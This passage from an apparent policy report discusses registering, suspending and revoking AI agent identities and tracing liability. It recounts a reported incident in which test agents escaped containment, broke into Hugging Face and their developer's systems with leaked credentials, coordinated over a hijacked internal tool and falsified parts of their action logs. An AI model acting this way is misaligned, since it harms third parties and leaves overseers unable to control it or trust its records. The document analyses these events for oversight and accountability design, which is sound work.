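A government could get round the technical protections without breaking them by requiring every website to ask for the principal's real name. PPIDs would still work as designed, but they would no longer protect anyone. Legal limits are therefore necessary too, though they are weaker than technical ones. Britain's judges couldn't strike down the identity card, but their criticism changed how the police used it within a week. Publishing how many records are opened each year, which kinds of office asked and why would give someone like Willcock grounds to object before thirty-nine agencies had access, as happened in Britain.

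The Dutch experience suggests planning how to destroy the records while the government is still friendly. Each month the escrow organisation could encrypt its tracing records with a new key, and destroy that key two years later. This would make every encrypted copy of the records unreadable without anyone having to find them all, as they would with a paper register. The key could be split between holders in several countries who each destroy their part, so that a single official who secretly kept one couldn't recover the records.

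This protects old records from a new government, but not future ones, because the new government could order the holders to stop destroying keys. It also means that someone who discovers after three years that an agent emptied a relative's account could no longer find out whose agent it was. Holders could keep the keys for large payments longer, which would help that victim, and destroy those for everyday purchases much sooner, since few people sue over small sums.

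## Suspending and cancelling an identity

"Cancelling" an agent's identity covers several different events. Somebody will want to do it when a thief copies the agent's key, when the charity that ran the agent shuts down, or when the agent starts sending the same invoice every minute.

| Event | For a person | For an agent | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A passport reaches its printed date | A token runs out after five minutes | The holder renews it |
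| Suspension | A bank freezes a mislaid card | A registry stops accepting the agent's key while somebody investigates | Yes, by lifting it |
| Revocation of a credential | A passport office cancels a stolen passport | The deployer cancels a copied key | No, but the holder can get a new one |
| Closing the record | A registrar records a death | A registry marks the agent as retired | Only if it was a mistake |

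A registry can revoke an agent's key or close its record, and choosing the wrong one does damage. If a charity's key leaks and the registry closes the record, the charity loses the history that made banks trust its agent. If the charity dissolves and the registry only revokes the current key, the record stays open, and somebody who gets into the old account could enrol a new key in the charity's name.

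Suspending or cancelling an agent's identity does not stop the software. A driver who loses a licence can still start the car, and an agent without a valid credential can keep running, use any other keys it holds and read whatever is on its own machine. Somebody who controls the computer has to end the program to stop it, and even that may not be enough if the agent has already passed work to other agents.

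Drake's registry design separates token expiry, disabling a device and closing the record unusually sharply. Tokens last about five minutes, and an owner can disable a lost device by using another one. Closing the record is permanent and requires a signature from one of the agent's active keys, so an owner who loses their only device can never close it. Drake accepts this deliberately, because otherwise an attacker could claim to have lost a device and take over the identity with a new one. A thief who controls the owner's device can close the record unless the owner has turned on an optional hold that lets the registrar block the request.

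### Deaths that never reached the record

Closing a person's record depends on somebody reporting the death. SSA OIG's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), an audit by the inspector general of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), found about 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier whose records showed no death. The Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000 people aged 100 or over were living in the country. Most of the others probably died before electronic reporting began. In some cases the agency already had the information. For example, it had given a man born in 1901 two Social Security numbers, and in 1988 it recorded his death under only one of them.

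Only about 44,000 of the people with open records were receiving payments, so the records cost less than their number suggests. But between 2016 and 2020 employers and individuals reported $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 Social Security numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older, and one of those numbers appeared on 405 wage reports. After a 2015 audit, the agency had considered marking such people as presumed dead, at a cost of $5.5 million to $9.7 million. It decided that the benefit was too small and that doing so might expose the details of living people. The backlog has probably shrunk since the 2023 audit. SentiLink's *What's Going on with SSA's "Death Master File"?* (2025), a fraud-prevention company's analysis, found that the agency was adding large batches of long-dead people to the file that spring.

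An agent register would fill up with dead entries much faster than a register of people, because people readily abandon software. If owners abandoned one in ten of the imaginary country's 6.5 million standing agents each year, the register would gain 650,000 dead entries a year. Anyone who found the old key to one of these entries could use it, since nobody would be watching for misuse.

A crashed agent can't report its own failure, so others have to infer it from missing signals. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a format for status reports in which each agent declares how often it will send a signal. If nothing arrives for two and a half times that interval, the server marks the agent unreachable. The server may treat it as offline after a further period, which the proposal recommends setting at 24 hours. After a day without a signal, it is reasonable to stop sending an agent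 work but much too early to close its record, because the owner may just have switched it off for the weekend. English courts usually wait seven years before presuming a missing person dead. A register could ask owners to confirm each agent once a year, suspend those whose owners don't answer, and close their records only after several more months.

### Living people recorded as dead

The opposite mistake, recording a living person as dead, is rarer but does more harm to the person concerned. *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (SSA OIG, 2026) reports that the SSA recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, were wrong. The error rate for recent deaths may be higher. Only about three million people die in the United States each year, so many of the entries were presumably old deaths, which are harder to get wrong.

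Some people are wrongly recorded as dead because a clerk typed the wrong number, others because a relative, a bank or another government office made a false report. The Social Security Administration shares its death records widely, so one wrong entry can lead to a closed bank account, a refused loan or a delayed tax refund. When the agency corrects an entry, it gives the person a letter to show to everyone who acted on the error.

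The auditors identified 24,219 beneficiaries with at least one false death record between 2020 and 2024, and examined 175 of their cases. In 78 of these, staff had not properly documented why the agency added or removed the death record. Without this documentation, it is harder for the agency to help the same person if another death report arrives, and it can't find out what keeps causing the errors.

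In April 2025 the SSA deliberately added 6,231 living immigrants to its death records on the orders of its acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, as SSA OIG (2025) confirmed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden. The immigrants had received their Social Security numbers legally, under temporary permission to stay that the government had since ended. CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants* reports that staff entered false dates of death, and describes the effect as "financial death" because banks rely on these records.

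A White House official told Axios that the immigrants whom the Social Security Administration had listed as dead were on a terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records (*Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool*, 2025). The government gave no evidence for this (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). The New York Times reported that the aim was to make them leave the country (cited in Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*). Nearly three dozen people had their records restored within days by going to an office and showing that they were alive.

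In early June the agency removed the death entries, and later that month it added a new marker showing that these people had no current immigration status. In 2026 a former SSA executive, Jeremiah Schofield, alleged that the Department of Homeland Security had also sent a list of 2.7 million more people to mark as dead. The agency's commissioner told Congress in June 2026 that the plan had not gone ahead (FedScoop, 2026).

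The listing worked because a death entry needs no justification. A bank that sees one closes the account without asking whether the government had grounds to punish the customer. If officials had needed to enter "number cancelled because of immigration status", somebody could have asked which law allowed it. An agent register should therefore use different codes for a retired agent, a stolen key and a cancellation meant to punish the owner, and require a named official for the last. A dishonest official could still enter a false code, but would have to sign it.

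### Cancelled passports that still work

A passport office can cancel a stolen passport in minutes, but the booklet still looks the same and its chip still carries a genuine signature. Officers in other countries can find out that it was cancelled only by looking it up. Interpol, the international police organisation, has kept a database of stolen and lost travel documents for this purpose since 2002.

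On 8 March 2014, two men boarded Malaysia Airlines flight 370 with Italian and Austrian passports stolen in Thailand. Interpol's database of stolen passports listed both, but nobody at the airport had checked it. The plane disappeared, and investigators found no sign that the two men were involved. Interpol said afterwards that in the previous year passengers had boarded flights more than a billion times without having their passports checked against the database. The United States was searching it about 250 million times a year, while many countries hardly used it.

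The database also depends on governments to report honestly. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey cancelled tens of thousands of passports belonging to suspected opponents and their relatives, and reported many of them to Interpol as lost or stolen, although their holders still had them. Romanian border police stopped the basketball player Enes Kanter, a prominent critic of Turkey's president, at Bucharest airport in May 2017 because Turkey had cancelled his passport. As with the American death records, a foreign officer who sees a passport listed as stolen has no reason to suspect a political decision.

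### Estonia's 760,000 cards

Estonians use the chip in their identity card to log in to banks and government services and to sign contracts. On 30 August 2017 a team led by Czech researchers told the Estonian authorities that many of these chips had a serious flaw. The chip's software chose the prime numbers behind each key from too small a set. Somebody who had a card's public key could work out its private key, then log in or sign as the cardholder without the card. The researchers estimated that this would cost roughly $20,000 in rented computing per card. They had told the chip's manufacturer about the flaw in February.

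The problem affected about 760,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The government announced it on 5 September, before finding a solution. It closed the public directory of keys, which would have given an attacker what they needed to start, but left the cards working. Local elections took place in October with online voting as planned. Suspending the cards immediately would have cut people off from services they used every day because of an attack that nobody was known to have carried out.

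Engineers spent those weeks preparing a replacement. The chips could also use elliptic-curve cryptography, which didn't have the flaw. From late October, cardholders could install new keys and certificates at home with a card reader, or go to a police office. So many people tried at once that the service struggled.

By then the researchers were about to present their full method at a conference, which would make an attack easier. At midnight on 3 November, the government suspended the certificates of all cards that still had the old keys. For the first few days it reserved the update service for about 35,000 people whose work depended on their cards, such as doctors. After that, everyone else could update their cards too, even though their certificates were suspended. The government revoked the certificates that were still suspended at the end of March 2018. By then holders had updated nearly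 500,000 cards, including the great majority of those in regular electronic use. Nobody has found a case of an attacker exploiting the flaw.

The replacement worked largely because of decisions the state had made before it knew about the flaw. It could give a chip new keys over the internet, so it didn't have to print 760,000 cards. The chip had a second type of cryptography to fall back on. Many people could also log in with a key on their phone's SIM card. The plastic card remained valid as proof of identity throughout, because the government suspended only the certificates. The government could also reverse the suspension, which it couldn't have done if it had revoked the certificates immediately.

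Agents should be easier to renew than identity cards, because they don't need a card reader. Renewing the keys of 6.5 million agents in one day would mean about 75 renewals a second, a modest load for a large online service. It is harder to tell which renewal requests are genuine. If an agent's only proof of identity is a key that an attacker may have worked out, the attacker can ask for the new key too. Each agent therefore needs a separate recovery route from the start, such as a key that its owner keeps offline. Small firms would also need a way to do their agents' work by hand while they waited for new keys.

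### Lists, live checks and short lifetimes

Once an issuer has cancelled a credential, it has to tell every relying party. It can do this by publishing a list of cancelled credentials that websites download regularly. A World Wide Web Consortium standard from 2025 uses one bit per credential, so the status of 6.5 million agents would fit in about 0.8 megabytes. A website that downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which agent it is dealing with, and it can keep working for a while if the issuer goes offline. But it won't detect a cancellation until its next download.

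The website could instead ask the issuer about each credential as it arrives. The answer is up to date, but the issuer then learns which agents visit which websites, and when. If the issuer doesn't answer, the website has to risk either rejecting valid credentials or accepting cancelled ones. Web browsers that checked website certificates this way usually accepted them when no answer came, so an attacker who could block the check could keep using a cancelled certificate. Let's Encrypt was handling about 340 billion of these queries a month before it shut the service down in August 2025, giving privacy as its main reason.

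The issuer could also use credentials that last only a few minutes and stop renewing them when something goes wrong. Websites would then only have to check whether a credential had expired. However, five-minute credentials for 6.5 million agents that run all day would require nearly 22,000 renewals a second, and every agent would stop if the issuer failed for longer than five minutes. Renewals show the issuer that an agent is active, but not necessarily which websites it visits. The issuer would learn that too if each credential named the website it was for, as Drake recommends to guard against misuse.

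The web has moved towards shorter certificate lifetimes, partly because neither lists nor live checks proved dependable. In April 2025 certificate issuers and browser makers voted to reduce the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt now also offers certificates that last about six days. Certificates this short-lived practically have to be renewed automatically. But an agent with a stolen six-day credential, working at two actions a second, could still take more than a million actions before it expired.

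### An agent that takes two actions a second

The damage depends on how long somebody takes to notice as well as how quickly the cancellation spreads. If an agent takes $v$ actions per second, the largest number of unauthorised actions is:

$$N = v\,(T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{cancel}})$$

$T_{\text{detect}}$ is the time before somebody orders the cancellation, and $T_{\text{cancel}}$ is the longest time before relying parties act on it. Suppose a thief takes over an agent that performs 2 actions a second, and the deployer notices after 10 minutes. By then the thief has taken 2 × 600 = 1,200 actions. If websites refresh their lists every 24 hours, one may have downloaded its copy just before the cancellation, which allows the thief another 2 × 86,400 = 172,800 actions.

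| Method | Longest delay after the order | Further actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List refreshed every 24 hours | 24 hours | 172,800 | 174,000 |
| One-hour token | 1 hour | 7,200 | 8,400 |
| Five-minute credential | 5 minutes | 600 | 1,800 |
| Signal from a parent agent | 40 seconds | 80 | 1,280 |
| Live check | About 1 second | 2 | 1,202 |

Replacing the daily list with five-minute credentials removes about 99% of the exposure. After that, faster detection makes more sense than a live check. Noticing the theft after five minutes instead of ten would prevent 600 actions. Replacing five-minute credentials with a live check would prevent 598, but it would also give the issuer a record of every visit.

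*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting a credential by the number of actions instead of by time. A credential good for 50 actions allows at most 50 more after cancellation, however fast the agent works. In the paper's simulation of a very fast agent, a time limit of 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised actions, while the action limit allowed 50. But as with the translator's €100 limit, sub-agents with separate allowances can still do more in total, and one action may be enough to delete a database.

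The row for a parent agent's signal comes from *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026). The parent signs a short message every ten seconds, and its sub-agents must attach a recent one whenever they prove their identity. A website can check the message using its own clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key. When the operator shuts the parent down, the messages stop, and the sub-agents lose access even if nobody can reach them.

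Deochake tested this with five working agents by killing the agent that directed them. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds measured. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 before the tokens expired. With the signals, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In a four-level group of 49 agents, killing the top one cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. The 90-fold improvement that Deochake reports comes from comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token. Compared with a five-minute credential, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

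Cancelling this quickly also blocks some honest agents. In a simulation where a tenth of the signals got lost, websites wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when they accepted signals up to 30 seconds old, and 1.11% when the limit was 10 seconds. A longer break in the parent's connection would stop all its sub-agents. The method also fails if a thief copies the parent's signing key, because the thief can then keep sending the signals.

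An issuer may also believe that a cancellation has taken effect when it hasn't. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which two servers received a cancellation and were supposed to pass it on to eight gateways, the programs that let agents reach files and databases. Both servers confirmed and stored the message, but the researchers blocked one of them from forwarding it. Its four gateways let through 112 of the 225 later calls, and all 112 took effect. The experiment shows that an issuer needs confirmation from the gateways themselves, and ideally evidence that no further actions got through. Its design fixed the share of calls let through in advance, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

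### Sub-agents, copies and unfinished work

Suppose the translator's post agent and tax agent both use the same bookkeeping agent, which uses a currency agent run by another company. The translator withdraws the post agent's permission to use the bookkeeper. If the system cancels everything below that permission, the tax agent loses a bookkeeper it is still entitled to use. Without the tax agent, the bookkeeper and the currency agent should both lose their authority, but a deployer that cancelled only the agents in its own records would miss the currency agent.

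Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for this. Draw a map $G$ of who has authorised whom, and list every agent that a chain of permissions reaches from the principal. Then remove the withdrawn permission $e$ and make the list again. The agents missing from the second list are the ones to cut off:

$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

In the example, no agent loses authority while the tax agent still uses the bookkeeper. If the translator withdraws both agents' permissions at once, the system has to remove both before making the second list. Checking them one at a time would cancel nothing, because each check would treat the other agent as still in place. This matters in practice because shared agents appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input that the researchers ran in LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents. In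 8 of them, agents were shared between deployers.

The rule assumes that one valid permission is enough and that the shared agent has not been compromised. If an attacker has hijacked the bookkeeper, all its permissions have to end, including those from the tax agent. Whoever orders a cancellation therefore has to say whether they are withdrawing a permission or reporting a compromised agent.

Cancelling an agent's identity may not stop its copies. A copy that uses the original's key loses access along with it, but a copy with its own key keeps working until somebody finds it. Somebody may also restore a backup that still has its old permissions from before the cancellation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) points out that most existing methods track delegations or workflows rather than agents that people replace, fork and roll back. One remedy is to number each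 version of a principal's permission. When the principal cancels version 4, relying parties refuse everything issued under it, including copies and restored backups that nobody knew about.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses numbered permissions in this way and also deals with unfinished work. In its example, an agent has made a reservation and placed a message in another company's queue. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its program has ended. The other company's system then processes the message and turns the reservation into a booking. MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, are two widely used protocols. Both treat cancellation as a request, which may arrive too late for the other side to honour.

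Zhu and Wang would put a barrier at the last point before the action takes effect, such as the airline's booking system. The barrier would refuse anything that depended on the old permission. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only retired the permission, but not when the operator also installed the barrier. If one of the companies involved doesn't answer, their system reports the outcome as unknown rather than recording the work as stopped.

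Even on one computer, a stop button may not stop everything. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used toolkits for running agents and found that none fully did what its controls implied. In some, a tool could finish its action after the operator had seen the run cancelled or timed out. Khan's solution is also a separate gate that every action must pass through. Operators therefore have good reason to check what happened in the outside world after stopping an agent, rather than rely on its status page.

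### Who may cancel, and how the principal can object

The principal should be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any time without giving a reason. A deployer needs to be able to suspend its own running copies quickly, but it has no good reason to close the principal's record, which may cover agents at other companies. A registrar that discovers a false enrolment could suspend it while investigating. A shop can refuse to deal with an agent, but its complaint alone shouldn't cut the agent off everywhere. Orders that bind all relying parties over the principal's objection are better left to a court or an independent regulator.

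Drake's system gives nobody that last power. This would have prevented anything like the 2025 death listings, but a victim of a criminal's agent can't get the agent's identity cancelled and has to rely on each website to block it. China's registration providers can cancel registrations themselves, which is faster but much easier to abuse.

Many cancellations will be automatic. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that revokes an agent's credential when its mandate expires, an administrator orders it, the owner's login session ends, the hardware fails a check or the agent's log has a break. When the company's login system sends a revocation notice, the design destroys the corresponding keys. Destroying a key is right when it has been stolen, but too drastic when there is only a suspicion, because nobody can restore the key afterwards.

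*Optional Traps* (2026) shows how a suspicion can be wrong. The researchers left fake credentials where attacking agents would find them, and the system revoked the access of any agent that used one. It caught three attacking agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them the fake credentials, and refused their next 58 requests while other agents kept their access. But in another run, a legitimate agent with the correct key in its instructions found a fake one, used it instead and lost its access. A human investigator would probably have cleared the agent in a few minutes.

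An emergency stop has to come before the hearing because it is meant to prevent harm that may be seconds away. The US Supreme Court accepted this sequence for passports in 1981. The government had cancelled the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was publicly exposing the agency's staff abroad. It gave him reasons and offered a prompt hearing afterwards. The court held that this was enough where his activities were likely to cause serious damage to national security.

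A rule for agents could allow an emergency suspension on little evidence, provided that it covered only the dangerous activity and lapsed after, say, 72 hours unless someone other than the person who ordered it agreed to extend it. Without an automatic end date, officials could use emergency suspensions as penalties without ever proving a violation. A penalty for past conduct is less urgent, so the principal should first see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. The order should state which rule the agent broke and when the ban ends.

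The registry must also tell the principal what it cancelled, who ordered the cancellation, why, and how to object. It should send this notice to the principal's phone or postal address, because a notice sent to the agent is no use if the agent has stopped. Police investigating a fraud may sometimes need to delay the notice, but a judge should decide how long they can do so.

An appeal also has to be safe to use. Schofield's account of the plan for 2.7 million more death entries, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), includes a conversation about what would happen when people went to a Social Security office to prove they were alive. Staff would send them to immigration officials, who would detain them. An owner who fears something similar will abandon the agent, and the registry may take the owner's silence as proof that it was right. Letting a lawyer or community organisation appeal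 on the owner's behalf would help.

If the appeal succeeds, the registry has to correct its own record and undo the effects of the cancellation. Websites that received the cancellation notice may have closed the agent's accounts or added it to their own blocklists. The registry should send the correction to everyone who received the original notice and follow up until they have all confirmed the correction, so that the owner doesn't have to contact each company.

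## Tracing harm to someone who answers for it

Cancelling an agent's identity can prevent further harm, but it doesn't compensate anyone for harm already done. Suppose an agent orders forty chairs from a furniture shop, has them delivered to a warehouse and never pays. To recover the money, the shop has to connect the order to a credential, the credential to a record, the record to a principal or deployer, and that person or company to a legal duty to pay. Different organisations hold the evidence for each connection and keep it for different lengths of time.

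| Connection | Evidence | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to credential | The signed request and the server log around it | The shop | As long as the shop chooses, often a few months |
| Credential to record | A list of all credentials, including expired ones, and the running copy that used each | The issuer and the deployer | At least six months for the logs of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act |
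| Record to principal | Enrolment documents, and the link between pseudonym and name | The registry or an escrow holder | Until the holder deletes the documents or destroys the key |
| Principal to duty | The mandate, the terms of sale and any insurance policy | The principal, the shop and the insurer | English courts accept most contract claims for six years |

A claim can fail because the shortest of these periods has run out. If the shop sues in the third year, a court will still hear the case, but the deployer may have deleted the log that showed whose session placed the order. Keeping every log for six years would prevent this, but would also create a large store of private information. A less burdensome rule would require everyone in the chain to preserve the relevant records as soon as somebody reports harm. That works for an unpaid order of chairs, which a shop notices within weeks,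 but not for a leaked medical file that surfaces years later.

### How the Hugging Face attack led back to OpenAI

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, investigators had to build this chain for agents that had no identity of their own. The agents had escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had informed the police and analysed more than 17,000 logged events. The company knew in detail what the agents had done, but it still knew almost nothing about who ran them and did not know which model was behind the attack. The attacker might have tricked a commercial model into helping, or run a freely downloadable one.

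OpenAI knew even less. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, but nothing yet linked this to the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack was connected to its agents on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had been storing in somebody's account at another company. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

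Each company had needed the other's evidence to recognise its own. This account of the match comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent evidence against itself but did have a reason to describe its response favourably. Three outside researchers spent six days at its offices, but their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), did not cover OpenAI's own investigation.

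Investigators also followed a false lead. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July. The maintainers of ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, had no part in running the agents. An unknown outsider had put a program online and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a genuine project, so anyone who relied on the label would have blamed the wrong people.

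### Whether a register would have helped

Agent IDs would probably not have helped Hugging Face identify the attackers. OpenAI never meant these agents to reach the internet, so it had no reason to give them credentials to use there. Once outside, they used other people's accounts, whose credentials had been left exposed online. OpenAI (2026) lists four such accounts on four services. Looking up those accounts in a perfect register would have led to four people who had nothing to do with the attack. Blocking agents without IDs would not have kept them out either, because the services could easily have taken them for the account holders.

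A much simpler record might have saved a few days. If companies that test dangerous agents had to list their servers in a directory, with a phone number answered at weekends, Hugging Face might have matched the server name in its evidence to OpenAI and called before publishing anything. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but on 19 July agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems, so an earlier call could have prevented some damage. This assumes that Hugging Face had already found the name and that the directory covered internal servers.

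Separate identities would have been more useful inside OpenAI. Many of its test agents shared one credential for internal software that they turned into a message board, so the credential didn't identify which agent had done what. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents chose their own names, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions. Reconstructing events would have been quicker and more reliable if OpenAI's systems had attached an identifier to every action and the agents couldn't alter it.

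But OpenAI's worst failure came when it already knew whose agents it was dealing with. On 27 June, two weeks before the height of the attack, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the internal software. They took the software offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. A register entry would have added nothing to what they knew. A duty to report the discovery to an outside body might have done more, because somebody with no stake in the test schedule would have asked whether it was safe to restart. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

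### When the trace ends at a false front

The Hugging Face trace ended at a large company that admitted what had happened. A fraud victim may instead trace the fraud to a company whose register entry is false. For years Companies House, which keeps the UK's company register, had almost no power to check the details that directors and owners sent in. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. People and businesses nevertheless searched the register 16 billion times in 2025.

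False entries that look ordinary do more damage than joke names, which are easy to spot. In 2025 Tax Policy Associates reported that one man had repeatedly registered fake banks under the names of real ones. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) describes three connected firms that helped set up more than 11,000 companies, mainly for clients in China. Thousands of these had no real presence in Britain, and many shared a single address where post piled up. A customer cheated by one of them could have found its number and registered office within a minute, but nobody would have opened letters sent there.

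Companies House gained the power to remove false information in March 2024. In one investigation into companies that had copied restaurants' identities, it removed 965 companies and 2,895 fraudulent appointments (Companies House, 2025). By March 2026 it had removed 151,000 registered office addresses, 119,000 addresses of directors and other officers, and 95,200 addresses of people who own or control companies. The register lists about 5.5 million companies, but the share of false entries can't be calculated from these counts, because one company can appear in all three and many false entries may remain. A misused address can belong to a real household, which then starts to receive demands for a stranger's debts.

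Compulsory identity verification began on 18 November 2025. A director proves their identity once, through a government login or an authorised firm such as an accountant, and receives a personal code. They then attach it to each company they help to run. New directors had to do this immediately, while most existing ones had up to a year.

A year later, about 90% of live companies had complied, and Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments. The compliance rate on 11 November was 88.1%, according to Salvador (2026), *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that the process also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data.

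This is evidence that most people obeyed the rule, but not that fraud fell, since honest directors were always the most likely to comply. Applications to close companies were 24% higher between November 2025 and March 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, and some of those companies may have been fronts whose owners didn't want to give their names. But owners of idle companies may have decided that the paperwork wasn't worth it, and Companies House also changed its fees in February.

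Enforcement has barely started. Companies House sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance between November 2025 and May 2026, and in May 183,000 controlling shareholders had still not complied. The first prosecutions ended in September with fines for three directors (Young, 2026, *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*). The checks still do not cover limited partnerships or companies that act as directors of other companies, and Spotlight on Corruption found no timetable for including them.

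Verification also doesn't establish who is in charge. Companies House counts the use of "front directors" among the common abuses of the register. These people lend their names to companies that somebody else controls, and one with a valid passport will pass the check. An agent register would attract the same abuse. A student might take €200 to enrol fifty agents for a stranger. The register would then lead an investigator to the student's real name and address, but the student would know nothing useful and have no money. To get further, the investigator would have to find out who paid for the agents' computing and where their earnings went, so payment records may be more useful than a copy of the student's passport.

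### What a trace leaves undecided

Records that identify the right account can still lead to the wrong person being blamed. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon. Its records showed money missing from their branches, but Horizon had faults that could create false shortfalls, and staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts remotely. Prosecutors treated a record of what happened in someone's account as proof of what that person did.

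Under European Union payment law, if a customer denies making a payment, the bank's record that somebody used the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer approved it. After a theft, the customer usually loses at most €50, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A similar rule would suit agents. A valid signature would give an investigator a starting point, and the deployer, which has the logs, would have to show what happened next.

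Suppose the translator's agent from the earlier examples sends €70 to the wrong bank account. The signature, the mandate and the register entry could be identical in all four of these situations:

| What went wrong | Evidence beyond the trace | Who should probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copied the agent's key | Network records that show where the request came from | The thief, or whoever let the key leak |
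| A fake invoice hijacked the agent | The invoice, and a log of what the agent read before it paid | The criminal, or a deployer that left out well-known protections |
| The translator typed the wrong account number | The original instruction | The translator |
| An update made the agent misread numbers | Tests from before and after the update, and other customers' complaints | The developer or deployer, depending on who could have caught the fault |

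The thief and the criminal will often be impossible to find, so in practice the dispute is usually between careless people and unlucky ones. A court can hold someone liable for causing the harm or for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. It can also enforce a promise to cover the loss, whoever was at fault.

The roles in the Hugging Face case are unusually simple, because OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and was the principal they worked for. But other people could have prevented part of the harm, since the agents used flaws in another company's software, weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and credentials that users had left exposed. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. KQED points out that OpenAI told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Computer crime laws mostly punish people who break in deliberately, so OpenAI's liability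 is more likely to depend on whether it was careless.

It takes much longer to investigate whether a company was careless than to identify its agents. OpenAI identified its agents within a day of the alert on 19 July, but the argument over what it owes could last for years. METR, the evaluation group that two of the outside researchers work for, wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded and whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Evidence can disappear in that time. Park reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general formally demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. The group's leader, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, accuses the company of badly managing a security test. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches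 Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August that the state had issued a subpoena.

The developer, deployer and user of an ordinary consumer agent are often three different parties, and each can blame the others. Under English law, if several parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can usually collect the whole sum from any one of them, who must then recover the others' shares. The victim of an agent would therefore need to trace only one liable party that can pay.

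New European Union rules on defective products should also help some victims. They cover products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court can presume that its product was defective. But the rules compensate people mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the translator couldn't use them to recover €70.

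Lawmakers can also decide in advance who has to explain what happened. A British number plate leads to a car's registered keeper, who may not have been driving. If the police ask who was, the keeper must tell them or risk a fine of up to £1,000, unless the keeper didn't know and couldn't reasonably have found out. An agent register could put a similar duty on the deployer, who would have to produce the log showing whose instructions the agent was following or pay for the harm. This would give deployers a strong reason to keep good logs. A principal who promptly reported a stolen key should not have to pay for what the thief did with it afterwards.

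### Making the agent itself answerable

Proposals in Argentina and the US state of Delaware would make an AI agent answerable through its own legal entity. Delaware's would be called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would make decisions for the AIC, which could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Each AIC would have a single member, either a person or a company, according to *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* by The Innovation Attorney.

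In a July commentary in Fortune (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, argue that a legal identity makes an agent "legible to law" and gives victims a defined target for damages. Both are interested parties because, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and Nay's company is building it.

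A state committee on business uses of AI proposed the law in June as a temporary testing ground, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). The 2 June draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), had no sponsor or bill number. Delaware's legislature ended its regular session on 30 June, so supporters will probably have to introduce the bill in the new legislature that meets in January 2027.

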